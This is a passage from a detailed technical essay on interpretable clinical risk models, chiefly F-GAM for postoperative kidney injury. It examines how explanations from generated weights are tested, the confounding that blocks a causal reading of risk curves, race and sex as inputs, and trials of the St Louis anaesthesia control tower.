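To prevent such solutions, Al-Shedivat and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards high conditional entropy, H(Y | θ). This is the uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains once the generated weights θ are known. For a yes-or-no outcome, it ranges from 0 bits, when the weights determine the outcome, to 1 bit, when both outcomes are equally likely given the weights.

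The estimate comes from applying one case's weights to the features of every case in a training batch and averaging the predictions. If the weights give every case a probability of 0.95, the average is also 0.95 and its entropy is 0.29 bits, so the weights largely determine the prediction. If they give half the cases 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, because the prediction depends on the features. With this term, the CEN trained on the artificial points selected linear models that separated the two classes within each context.

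The estimate is less suitable for surgical data. It treats the features as independent of the context, so it would apply a very ill patient's weights to the signals of healthy patients. The maximum conditional entropy is also lower for rare complications, because knowing the weights cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about the outcome. With kidney injury in 6.1% of patients, the entropy of the outcome is only 0.33 bits, so a conditional entropy of 0.3 bits would be close to the maximum, although it looks low on a scale from 0 to 1.

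### How much the Ugandan survey answers added

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much the features add to accuracy, compared with predicting from the weights alone:

(δ − 1) / log K − ε

Here δ is a lower limit on the conditional entropy in bits, K is the number of classes, the logarithm has base 2, and ε is the upper limit on the full model's error rate. With two classes, log K is 1 and δ cannot exceed 1, so the bound is at most −ε and can never show that the features contributed anything. With ten classes, the bound can reach 0.70 − ε, so it can be useful.

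The proof loses the two-class case by simplifying Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If e is the error rate of the best guess from the weights alone, the inequality is

h(e) + e log(K − 1) ≥ H(Y | θ)

where h(e) = −e log e − (1 − e) log(1 − e). The proof replaces h(e) with its largest possible value, 1. With two classes, log(K − 1) is zero, so h(e) is the only term that contains any information about e. Keeping it gives a usable bound, h(e) ≥ H(Y | θ).

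For the poverty task in Uganda, Al-Shedivat and colleagues report conditional entropies of about 77% for the linear model M1 and 72% for M2. These must be in bits, or equivalently percentages of the maximum, because the maximum in natural-logarithm units is 0.69. Solving h(e) = 0.77 gives an error rate of 22.5%, and h(e) = 0.72 gives 19.9%. The full CEN had an error rate of 18.5%.

The bound is nearly exact here because the network usually chose either M1 or M2. An entropy of 0.77 bits among the household clusters assigned to M1 means that 22.5% of them belong to the less common class, which is also the error rate from always guessing the more common class. On these figures, the survey answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 4 percentage points over the choice of model alone. This difference amounts to two to six clusters in a test set of 142 and is within sampling error.

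Al-Shedivat and colleagues took the high entropies and high accuracy together as grounds for confidence in the explanations. The calculation gives much weaker grounds, but it has two limitations. First, accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between the classes, so the answers may matter more for the predicted probabilities. Second, the entropies are approximate and fit poorly with another result. A logistic regression on the image features alone was right for 62.5% of clusters, but the entropies imply that the choice between M1 and M2, which depends only on the images, would be right for about 78% to 80%. The regression may have overfitted, since it had 4,096 image features and 500 training clusters.

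### When the baseline term carries the risk

An F-GAM prediction can depend mostly on the static attributes without being faulty. A frail patient having major heart surgery may face a high risk however smoothly the operation goes, and the baseline term should carry that risk. If the signals add little, their contributions should be small, so that a doctor can see how little they add. An entropy penalty that covered the baseline term would push the model to discard real information about the patient's risk.

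The weights can make risk from the static attributes look like risk from a signal. Suppose one signal's curve stays between 0.9 and 1.1 for every patient, and its weight is 2 for a high-risk patient and 0.2 for a low-risk one. The signal's contribution is then about 2 for the first patient and 0.2 for the second, so the signal seems to explain the difference in their risk, although its value barely affects either contribution. Subtracting a reference value of 1.0 from the curve corrects this, and the high-risk patient's contribution then lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

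F-GAM's weights can encode only the risk predicted from the static attributes, whereas a mesomorphic network's weights could encode the entire prediction.

Cui and colleagues do not report a model trained on the static attributes alone, so it is unknown how much of F-GAM's accuracy in St Louis comes from the signals.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless weights

In the triangle experiments with PiNets, Lobet and Chiaromonte measured how badly weights can fail while predictions stay accurate. They generated the images, so they knew which pixels the weights should mark. Their score is the share of the triangles' area that the weights mark, multiplied by the share of the remaining area left unmarked. Weights unrelated to the triangles' positions score at most about 0.25, because an average weight of m gives a score of about m(1 − m).

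They trained 30 networks of each design and normally kept only those that classified at least 98% of validation images correctly. The networks with the simple decoder still scored near chance.

Lobet and Chiaromonte propose four criteria for judging explanations. The table applies them to F-GAM.

| Criterion | Requirement | F-GAM |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | The explanation identifies what is really relevant | Unknown without outside evidence |
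| Aligned | The explanation directly produces the prediction | Yes, for the signals |
| Robust | The explanation does not depend on context that it leaves unmarked | No, because static attributes set the weights |
| Sufficient | The marked information is enough to recover the prediction | Only together with the baseline term |

The robustness criterion suits images better than patients. A network shouldn't rely on a nearby litter box to recognise a cat, but F-GAM's weights are supposed to depend on attributes such as whether a patient has kidney disease. The criterion is still useful for revealing that F-GAM's display of contributions leaves out the attributes that set the weights.

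For PiNets, Lobet and Chiaromonte test robustness and sufficiency by multiplying the image by its weights, feeding the result back into the network and checking how much accuracy changes. Changing the decoder was the most important fix for poor weights, but others helped. Penalizing differences between the original weights and those from the second pass made predictions more stable, as did averaging ten networks. Showing the network the correct pixels for 25 images, 3% of the training examples, made the weights almost perfect.

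However, built-in weights were not always better than a post-hoc method. PiNets with a suitable decoder clearly beat Grad-CAM, a common way to explain image networks, when both were used without adjustment. After Lobet and Chiaromonte chose the best cut-off for turning each method's scores into marked and unmarked pixels, PiNets needed an additional fix, such as averaging, to match Grad-CAM.

A more detailed training target also seems to help. In another experiment, a PiNet learned only how much of each satellite image was flooded, but its weights still showed roughly where the water was. Their overlap with hand-drawn maps of the water was 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on the maps. By analogy, training F-GAM to predict the size of the creatinine rise, instead of whether it crosses a threshold, might constrain the weights more. Clinical modellers will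 rarely have an equivalent of the hand-drawn maps, since nobody knows how much heart rate should count for a particular patient.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces the features with the largest contributions by their average values and checks whether the prediction changes as expected. Eisenberg and colleagues applied one to TICL3 on ten datasets. They measured the correlation between the number of features replaced and the total fall in the predicted class's probability. The correlation was 0.470 for TICL3's own contributions and highest, at 0.534, for REAL-X, a feature selector that Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid encoded answers.

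Another test on the same data reversed this order. Eisenberg and colleagues gave the selected features to a separate classifier and measured how well it reproduced the original predictions. TICL3 scored highest, at 0.886, and REAL-X scored lowest, at 0.500.

A less accurate model can also do better on a deletion test. When Eisenberg and colleagues removed TICL3's local correction and kept only the shared linear model, the deletion score rose from 0.530 to 0.610, although accuracy fell by almost 14 percentage points. The score probably rose because a single linear model responds very regularly to deletion.

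F-GAM would do well on a deletion test for the same reason. Moving a signal from its current value to its reference value lowers the log-odds by exactly the signal's contribution relative to that reference. Removing positive contributions one by one therefore always lowers the predicted risk, even in an F-GAM trained on randomly shuffled outcomes, so the test confirms little about an additive model beyond its arithmetic.

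Deletion also creates unusual inputs, such as a patient with an average maximum heart rate but a very high mean. Some tests account for this by retraining the model after deletion. Jethani and colleagues point out that retraining fails when an explanation encodes the answer, because the retrained model can learn the code. In the digit example, it would learn which pixel position stands for which digit.

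Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator model on random subsets of the features. Each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the case, so the pattern of missing features carries no information. The evaluator then receives the features that the explanation selected. It could not recognise digits from single pixels, so its low accuracy would reveal the code. A hospital could adapt this to F-GAM by always giving the evaluator the static attributes and randomly hiding signals during training. It could then check how well the evaluator predicts from the three signals with the largest contributions.

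### Tests with planted features

With artificial data, the modeller knows which features produced the outcome and can check whether an explanation identifies them. Eisenberg and colleagues used four artificial tasks in which the relevant features differ from case to case. They scored how well each method recovered these features by F1, which combines the share of selected features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are selected, and equals 1 when the selection is perfect. The table compares TICL3 with LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, both applied to TabICLv2, the foundation model behind TICL3.

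| Explanation | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL3's own coefficients | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| LIME on TabICLv2 | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 |
| Kernel SHAP on TabICLv2 | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.556 |

Both post-hoc methods and two others based on gradients did better on every task, though some of the leads are tiny. Eisenberg and colleagues do not regard them as direct competitors, because the scores they produce are not used to make the prediction. That matters to a doctor who wants to know how the alarm's number was calculated. A researcher looking for risk factors may care more about finding the right features, so an approximate explanation of a flexible model can be more useful than an exact explanation of a simpler one.

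Kadra and colleagues tested mesomorphic networks on XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial datasets for evaluating explanations. One of its metrics, faithfulness, measures how well the importance scores match the changes in the prediction when features are removed, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Explanation | Linear data | Non-linear data | Piecewise data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesomorphic network | 0.987 | 0.621 | 0.841 |
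| LIME | 0.882 | 0.796 | 0.929 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| TabNet | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | −0.079 | 0.091 |

The generated weights were the most faithful of these on linear data but were less faithful than LIME and Kernel SHAP on the other two datasets. A likely reason is that changing a feature also changes the weights, and the contributions don't account for that change. F-GAM should not have this problem.

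The ranking also depends on the measure. On infidelity, an error measure, the mesomorphic network was best or tied for best on all three datasets. On a version of faithfulness with retraining, every method scored between −0.060 and 0.050 on the non-linear data, so that test could not be used to separate good explanations from random scores. The post-hoc methods explained a black-box network of similar design, so each score depends on both the model and the explanation. These scores are all for uncorrelated features, whereas surgical signals are strongly correlated, and Kadra and colleagues found that performance fell as correlation increased.

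In time series, post-hoc explanation methods can also fail to identify which signals matter. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated artificial series with 50 signals and 50 time steps and planted the relevant information in known places. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks and applied ten of these methods to the networks with accuracy above 95%. The methods often found the right time steps but not the right signals. When one signal mattered at a time step, nearly all the signals at that step received high scores.

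Ismail and colleagues also compared these results with deletion tests. The methods whose chosen features caused the steepest fall in accuracy when deleted usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not prove that a method had found the right features. They improved the results substantially by scoring each time step first and then the signals within the important steps.

These experiments covered post-hoc explanations of networks that mix signals, with architectures from 2020 or earlier, but they suggest a benefit of models such as PatWay-Net, which process each signal separately. In such a model, a contribution from heart rate cannot be attributed to blood pressure merely because both were measured at the same time.

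### Attention as an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction. The argument that they do is similar to the one for generated weights. The model computes attention before the prediction and uses it to scale each input, so an input with an attention weight of zero adds nothing to the weighted sum at that step.

A common objection is that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. If lactate and platelet count each have a score of 1, and their attention weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 1, and reversing the weights does not change it. A doctor who concluded from the weights that lactate mattered more would be relying on a difference that did not affect the prediction. Defenders can reply that this depends on the scores. With scores of 2 and −1, the original weights would give 1.1 and the reversed weights −0.1. Finding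 alternative weights for one patient is also much easier than training a model that produces them for every patient and stays accurate.

Another objection is that earlier layers in many networks mix the inputs before the attention weights multiply them, so the item labelled "heart rate" may also contain information about blood pressure. Later layers may then transform the weighted sum again. Lobet and Chiaromonte see promise in scores that a network computes before its prediction, but say that complex calculations between the scores and the prediction limit what the scores explain.

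On this view, the weights in I-STraTS and AICare are better candidates for explanations than those in most attention models, because the weighted scores add up to the log-odds. The weighted scores are more informative than the attention weights alone, which omit the size and sign of each score.

The results for TabNet, a network that uses attention to select features for each case, support the critics. Its faithfulness scores are barely better than random on two datasets and worse than random on the third. But these results cover one design and three artificial datasets, and TabNet's output is not a simple sum of its inputs multiplied by their attention weights.

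### Tests for a clinical model

A hospital can check whether a trained F-GAM uses its signals by grouping test patients with similar static attributes, shuffling their complete sets of signals within each group, and recalculating the predictions. Each patient keeps their own weights, baseline term and outcome but receives another patient's heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. If the cross-entropy loss hardly rises, the signals add little to the accuracy of the predictions, however large their contributions look.

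The grouping is important because shuffling signals among all patients would often combine a very ill patient's weights with a healthy patient's signals, and the loss could rise just because such combinations are rare. Shuffling within a group of patients with identical static attributes leaves the expected loss unchanged if the signals carry no further information about the outcome. Real patients rarely match on fifty attributes, so the hospital would have to match them on a few important ones, such as type of surgery and predicted baseline risk, which would make the result approximate.

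To test heart rate alone, the hospital should shuffle all the heart-rate summaries as a group, because shuffling only the maximum could give a patient a maximum below her mean.

The shuffling test shows what the trained model uses. To find out how much the signals could add, the hospital needs a separate model trained on the static attributes alone, since F-GAM's baseline term is not a substitute. If both models were ideal, the difference between their expected losses would be

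H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, X)

where S stands for the static attributes and X for the signals. This is the information that the signals provide about the outcome beyond the static attributes.

Suppose the static model has a loss of 0.195 and F-GAM has a loss of 0.185 (both numbers are invented). A model that gives every patient a kidney-injury risk of 6.1% has a loss of 0.230. The signals then account for 0.010 of F-GAM's total improvement of 0.045, or about 22%. A doctor could read every contribution correctly and still learn nothing about the source of the other 78%. The hospital should repeat the comparison on several splits of the data, because a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

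Neither test checks whether the individual weights are right. To check them, a modeller can keep the real patients' static attributes and signals but simulate their outcomes from a known formula. The formula might give maximum heart rate a weight of 2 in patients with kidney disease and 1 in the others, and give body temperature no effect. An F-GAM trained on these outcomes should give heart rate about twice as much weight in patients with kidney disease as in the others, and the contribution from temperature should be nearly flat. Using the real signals preserves their correlations, which tests on independent artificial features lack. The simulated complication should also be as rare as the real one, since a method that recovers the weights from 6,000 cases may fail with 489.

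One simulation should make the outcome depend only on the static attributes. Any large contribution from a signal, measured relative to that signal's reference, is then a false finding, and its size shows how much to discount similar contributions in the real model. Another simulation should include a pattern that F-GAM cannot represent, such as a blood-pressure threshold that depends on whether the patient has hypertension, so that the modeller can see which misleading weights result.

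## Patient groups, causation and clinical use

A doctor using F-GAM can see that a patient's heart-rate weight is 1.5, but not why the weight network produced 1.5 rather than 0.5. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in CENs, where the step from context to weights is "still uninterpretable". They suggest that methods for selecting the relevant parts of the context might help, but they do not test any. For now, a hospital would have to study the weight network by comparing its inputs with the weights it produces.

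### Auditing the weight network

The weight network takes little compute to run, so an auditor can calculate the weights for every past patient. The auditor must first give every curve a common scale, sign and reference value. The simplest check is then to plot each weight against age, or to compare its average in patients with and without a diagnosis such as diabetes. If the weight on low blood pressure fell steadily after the age of 60, an anaesthetist would probably want to know why. But older patients also have more kidney disease, so a plot against age alone can mislead.

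A small decision tree can take several attributes into account. The auditor fits a tree with a few splits to predict the heart-rate weights from patients' attributes. Suppose the tree splits on kidney disease and then on age, and its four groups have average weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.4 and 1.9. If these groups account for 95% of the variance in the weights, the tree is a good summary. If they account for 40%, the tree misses much of how the network sets the weights, and a doctor shouldn't use it to explain one patient's weight. The tree is itself a post-hoc explanation, with the usual risk that it picks one of two overlapping attributes, such as a high creatinine level instead of a diagnosis of kidney disease. When a tree reproduces the weights almost perfectly, the hospital could replace the network with the tree, which would make the whole calculation of that weight readable.

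Neither check shows whether the network had enough data. The 49-year-old woman in Cui and colleagues' plots, for example, had both kidney disease and cirrhosis. If 2% of the roughly 74,800 training patients had cirrhosis, 15% of those also had kidney disease, and a fifth of that group were under 50, there would have been about 45 patients like her. If 20% of them developed kidney injury, the network would have had about nine cases from which to learn the weights of ninety signals for such a patient. It would then extrapolate from patients who share only some of her conditions. A display could show the number of similar training patients next to the weights, or warn the doctor when that number is very small.

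The static attributes include ongoing dialysis, but Cui and colleagues excluded dialysis patients from the kidney-injury data. That attribute therefore had the same value for everyone, and the network could not learn from training how to handle patients on dialysis. If given a dialysis patient's data, the software would still output a full set of weights.

Inspecting weights can expose errors in the data, but people still have to recognise them. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues plotted the weights for individual patients in SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill patients, they noticed and removed a variable that directly recorded death in hospital. The published plot still includes other leaked information from after the patient entered the study, such as the time until discharge.

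### Race and sex as inputs

F-GAM's static attributes include race and sex, so either can change the weight on every signal as well as the baseline term. Cui and colleagues do not report how large these changes are.

The best argument for letting a model weight a signal differently by race comes from the pulse oximeter, which can be less accurate on darker skin. Sjoding and colleagues (2020), cited by Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas, compared oximeter readings with direct measurements in arterial blood. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% of those for White patients. A risk model that treats these readings alike will tend to underestimate the danger for Black patients. F-GAM would have the same problem, because its signals include the mean and minimum oximeter readings and the fractions of surgery spent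 below 90% and 85%.

Race is a crude substitute for skin tone, however, and a different weight would not correct the error properly. Suppose the risk curve is zero at a true oxygen level of 92% or more and rises by 0.1 for each point below that. If the device reads three points too high for a patient, a reading of 93% means a true level of 90%, and the signal should add 0.2 to the log-odds. F-GAM multiplies the curve's height at 93%, which is zero, by the patient's weight, so the signal adds zero whatever the weight is. Weighting fails because it can only stretch the curve vertically, and the error shifts the curve sideways. Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas' proposal to adapt the oximeter's formula avoids this problem because it corrects the reading before any risk model uses it.

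The main argument against using race comes from kidney medicine. A widely used 2009 equation estimates kidney function from creatinine, age, sex and race, and multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient's kidneys therefore looked healthier than those of a White patient with the same creatinine, age and sex, which could delay referral to a specialist or a place on the transplant list. A 2021 version dropped race but kept age and sex.

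Comparisons with directly measured kidney function show that dropping race also had a drawback. The old equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 millilitres per minute (adjusted for body size) in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. An equation without race that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, is more accurate and has smaller differences between the groups. So in both examples, a better measurement helps more than a correction by race.

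Race corrections are harder to notice in F-GAM than in the kidney equation, which had a single published multiplier that doctors could debate. In F-GAM, race can affect close to ninety weights and the baseline term, by amounts that depend on the patient's other attributes. An auditor can measure these effects by changing only the recorded race of each past patient and computing how much each weight and the predicted risk change.

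Even without race as an input, the network might reproduce much of race's effect from other attributes, so a hospital should train the model with and without race and check both versions within each group. Among Black patients given a 10% risk, about 10% should develop kidney injury, and the same should hold for other groups. This check is reliable only if injuries are recorded equally well in every group. Cui and colleagues excluded patients with no creatinine test after surgery, so if doctors test some groups less often, more of those groups' injuries will be missing from the data.

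The same audit works for sex, where the case for keeping the input is stronger. Men have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine, which is why the 2021 kidney equation still includes sex. That justifies adjusting creatinine for sex, but not every sex difference a network might learn in the weights of other signals, such as painkiller use.

### Reading the heart-rate curve

The two women in Cui and colleagues' plots were selected at random, and the one who was already ill later developed kidney injury. An anaesthetist who saw how steeply her curve rises between 100 and 110 beats per minute might be tempted to give a drug that slows the heart.

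Cui and colleagues warn against this because a fast heart rate is often a sign of another problem, such as dehydration, and that problem endangers the kidneys. Dehydration is a confounder here because it affects both the heart rate and the outcome.

An invented example shows how far a confounder can mislead. Suppose the risk of kidney injury is 20% in dehydrated patients and 4% in all others, regardless of heart rate. A fast heart rate occurs in 80% of dehydrated patients and 10% of the rest. Dehydration is present in 20% of patients in an ill group and 2% in a healthy group.

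| | Ill patients | Healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of kidney injury with a fast heart rate | 14.7% | 6.2% |
| Risk of kidney injury with a slower heart rate | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Difference in log-odds | 1.22 | 0.45 |

A model trained on heart rate but not dehydration would correctly learn that a fast heart rate is associated with more kidney injury, and it would give heart rate 2.7 times as much weight in ill patients. But in this example heart rate has no effect on the kidneys. The weights differ because a fast heart rate is more often a sign of dehydration in the ill group. Slowing the heart would not prevent injuries in either group, but giving fluids to the dehydrated patients might.

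The steeper curve for the ill woman could arise in the same way, or her kidneys could tolerate a fast heart rate less well. The curve looks the same in both cases, so fitting it to her does not make it an estimate of what treatment would do for her.

### Phenylephrine and confounding by treatment

The phenylephrine curve is even harder to interpret because the signal is a treatment. If its downward slope at low doses were causal, giving every patient a low dose of phenylephrine would protect their kidneys.

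Anaesthetists give phenylephrine when blood pressure is low, so the dose reflects both the patient's condition and the doctor's response. Cui and colleagues doubt that large doses themselves protect the kidneys, but they note good evidence that untreated low blood pressure harms the kidneys. A moderate dose may mean that the patient's low pressure was mild and promptly treated. A dose near zero may mean that the patient needed a stronger drug, such as norepinephrine, straight away.

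A phenylephrine dose of zero may mean that the patient received norepinephrine instead, or equally that the patient's blood pressure never fell and no drug was needed. F-GAM can't distinguish these two patients within the phenylephrine term, because its signals do not interact. Norepinephrine has its own curve, which can add risk for the patient who received it, but the zero phenylephrine dose contributes the same amount to both patients' risk, and that amount is a compromise between them.

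Lee and colleagues' additive model of deaths after surgery has the opposite pattern. For one patient who died, a phenylephrine infusion of 45 micrograms per minute at the end of surgery added 0.191 to the log-odds, and a maximum rate of the same value added another 0.176. The two models don't strictly contradict each other, because one predicts kidney injury from the total dose and the other predicts death from infusion rates, and a patient who still needs an infusion when surgery ends is probably quite ill. It is much more plausible that both sets of curves mostly reflect which patients receive the drug than that phenylephrine protects the kidneys and increases the risk of death.

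Other curves in Lee and colleagues' model are also unsuitable as treatment advice. Shorter anaesthesia contributes more to the predicted risk of death, but surgeons would not prolong an operation for that reason. A lower minimum diastolic pressure raises the predicted risk, while a lower average diastolic pressure reduces it. Lee and colleagues conclude that changing a feature may not reduce a particular patient's risk.

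### What a causal reading would require

For a patient with static attributes s, the causal effect of raising the maximum heart rate from 100 to 110 is

P(injury if heart rate were set to 110, s) − P(injury if heart rate were set to 100, s)

The two probabilities refer to the same kind of patient under different actions. F-GAM instead compares patients who reached 110 with patients who did not. The two comparisons agree only under strong conditions.

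The action has to be specific, because one curve for heart rate cannot describe the effects of different ways of lowering it. A doctor can use fluids, pain relief, deeper anaesthesia or a beta-blocker, and these could affect the kidneys in quite different ways.

The model also has to account for everything that affects both the heart rate and the kidneys. F-GAM includes blood pressure, fluids and dozens of diagnoses, which probably removes some of the confounding, but it has no direct measure of dehydration and omits the anaesthetist's judgement of how the patient looked. The data must also include comparable patients at both heart rates. If nearly all patients with cirrhosis and kidney disease reach 110, the data contain little information about what would have happened to them at 100.

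Timing creates a further difficulty, particularly for drugs. For example, a doctor gives phenylephrine for low blood pressure at 10:00. The drug raises the pressure by 10:05, which affects whether the doctor gives more. Blood pressure is therefore both a reason for the drug and a result of it. If the model holds blood pressure constant, its estimate of the drug's effect excludes the benefit of raising the pressure. If the model leaves blood pressure out, the drug appears to harm the patients who needed it. Methods such as marginal structural models can handle this, but they require the order of events, which F-GAM's whole-surgery summaries omit.

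A patient-specific effect requires all of this to hold within every group of patients that receives different weights. The invented example fails here because confounding differs between the ill and the healthy patients, so the model gives them different weights. Randomised trials avoid confounding, but they rarely have enough patients to estimate effects for small groups. Even for the average patient, the pooled trials of personal blood pressure targets described earlier could not establish whether the targets protect the kidneys.

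All this fits poorly with one of Cui and colleagues' two requirements for an interpretable model, that it be "actionable". They define an actionable model as one that shows how to modify the inputs to get "the desired output". F-GAM does this in a narrow sense, since a doctor can read off the heart rate at which the model would predict a lower risk. But the output is a prediction, and the doctor wants to change what happens to the patient. Cui and colleagues themselves tell clinicians in their discussion not to assume that the curves show causes.

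Their more modest proposal, to show the curves to a clinician who answers an alert, avoids the contradiction. A large heart-rate contribution would be a reason to look for the diagnosis behind the fast heart rate. The curves don't need to show causal effects for this use, but they do need to lead doctors to the right diagnosis more quickly than the ordinary monitors do. Cui and colleagues did not test whether they would.

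### Experiments on visible explanations

Clinicians say they want explanations. Lee and colleagues describe a hospital where only 16% of staff found the sepsis alert helpful and only 9% said it had changed their treatment of the patient. Staff most often suggested showing which factors had led to the alert. In *User-Centered Design of a Machine Learning Dashboard for Prediction of Postoperative Complications*, Fritz, Pugazenthi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 anaesthesia clinicians at Cui and colleagues' university. The clinicians cared more about risks they could prevent than about fixed ones, and they wanted information on how to act on a risk estimate. F-GAM suits the preference for preventable risks because it separates signals from static attributes, but clinicians can't safely use its curves to decide how to act.

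Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions are mostly discouraging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) is the most relevant to generated weights because it compares a model whose workings people can see with an identical model whose workings are hidden. Its experiments were randomised and preregistered, with 3,800 participants in total. The models differed only in their number of inputs and in whether participants could see inside them.

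People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. The participants were not doctors and the task was not medical, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But F-GAM has about ninety weighted signals, so if overload is the cause, the problem could easily be worse in an operating room.

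*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023) tested clinicians on written cases. Standard predictions with explanations raised their diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. These explanations could have alerted clinicians to the bias because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

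These explanations were for images. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's results are a reason not to assume that a signed list of contributions is easier to check than a highlighted scan. It might be, since an anaesthetist can recognise an implausible heart-rate curve.

Some of the apparent benefit of explained predictions comes from the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinician studies, rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a highlighted image. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% when the highlighted image was added. Only the gain from the prediction was significant. Since the conditions always came in the same order, practice may also have contributed to the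 gains.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved the accuracy of remote diagnosis. But all the advice participants saw was correct, so anything that made them trust it more would have raised their score. The same increase in trust would do harm when the advice is wrong.

None of these experiments used curves scaled to the patient. A fair test of F-GAM would randomise anaesthetists to see no prediction, the predicted risk alone, or the risk with the patient's curves. Some cases would need to include wrong predictions, and some would need misleading curves like the one for phenylephrine. Comparing the second and third groups would measure what the curves add. Hegselmann and colleagues found that doctors can read such plots correctly, which is encouraging but doesn't show how they would use them.

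### What happened in St Louis

Cui and colleagues named prospective deployment as a next step. The obvious place for it at their hospital, Barnes-Jewish, was a control tower from which anaesthesia clinicians monitor many operating rooms remotely. Avidan (2020) explains in *Anesthesiology Control Tower*, the project's final report to its funder, that the team built F-GAM to show how the predicted risk would change if an input took a different value. At that point, the tower's clinicians could not yet see any of the team's predictions. The hospital had a nearly live data stream but still needed a display.

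Avidan also mentions that, because complications are rare, the team repeated the positive cases in the training data and weighted cases inversely. This would matter for such a display because repetition alone distorts the probabilities. If every patient with kidney injury appears ten times, the log-odds rise by log 10, or 2.3, and a true risk of 6.1% is displayed as 39%. The inverse weighting may or may not have cancelled this distortion. Ranking measures such as the AUROC would not reveal it, so a hospital would have to compare predicted with observed risks before displaying the numbers.

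When the display was introduced, it used other models. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes a random forest, which the team replaced in February 2022 with boosted trees trained on newer records. Clinicians saw a probability for each complication and a list of the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. The protocol cites F-GAM as earlier work and uses its accuracy to plan the trial's size. F-GAM's predictions apparently never appeared on the tower's screens, and the protocol does not explain why.

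The replacement models used only information from before surgery, so they had no heart-rate or blood-pressure curves. Comparing them with F-GAM gives a rough idea of how much the signals add to accuracy, a question the F-GAM study left open. For kidney injury, the random forest without signals had an AUROC of 0.799 and an AUPRC of 0.275, compared with 0.824 and 0.264 for F-GAM with signals. Both results come from the same hospital and period, with 6.1% of patients injured and test sets of about 21,000. The splits and some inputs differ, so small gaps mean little. Still, most of F-GAM's accuracy seems to have been available before surgery, from the part of the model that cannot be interpreted.

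In focus groups described in the protocol, most users said that confidence intervals around the predicted risks would overwhelm them. This complicates the advice to show doctors how uncertain a weight is.

*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the trial's results. In the trial, 89 clinicians reviewed 5,071 patients, with the reviews randomised to take place with or without the display. The clinicians then rated each patient's risk of death and of kidney injury.

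| | With display | Without display | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, death (weighted kappa) | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
| Agreement with the model, kidney injury (weighted kappa) | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 (0.21 to 0.29) |
| Clinicians' AUROC, death | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.013 (−0.070 to 0.097) |
| Clinicians' AUROC, kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091) |

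Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The display clearly brought the clinicians' assessments closer to the model's predictions, but it did not clearly make them more accurate. The published conclusion that machine learning did not improve the clinicians' performance is too firm for kidney injury, because the interval includes 0.07, which the protocol had set as the smallest worthwhile difference. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because the clinicians received both or neither.

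It was part of TECTONICS, a much larger trial of the control tower. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) compares 35,302 patients whose operating rooms could receive advice from the tower with 36,625 who had usual care. Kidney injury occurred in 7.0% of the first group and 7.1% of the second (relative risk 0.99, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.06). In both groups, 1.8% of patients died within 30 days. Rates of respiratory failure (3.2% in both) and delirium in intensive care (32.6% and 32.1%) did not differ significantly either.

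TECTONICS tested a service in which experienced staff reviewed records and passed on alerts. Predictions were only a small part of that service, so the trial is weak evidence about whether F-GAM would have worked. It does show that turning remote warnings into fewer complications is hard. The tower reviewed a third of the patients in its group and sent alerts about 2,044 of them, or 6% of the group. If 15% of those 2,044 would have developed kidney injury and the alerts prevented a quarter of these cases, there would have been about 77 fewer injuries, some 3% of the group's total. A trial of 72,000 patients would probably not have detected that difference. Operating-room staff followed only about half of the recommendations in a sample that the researchers checked.

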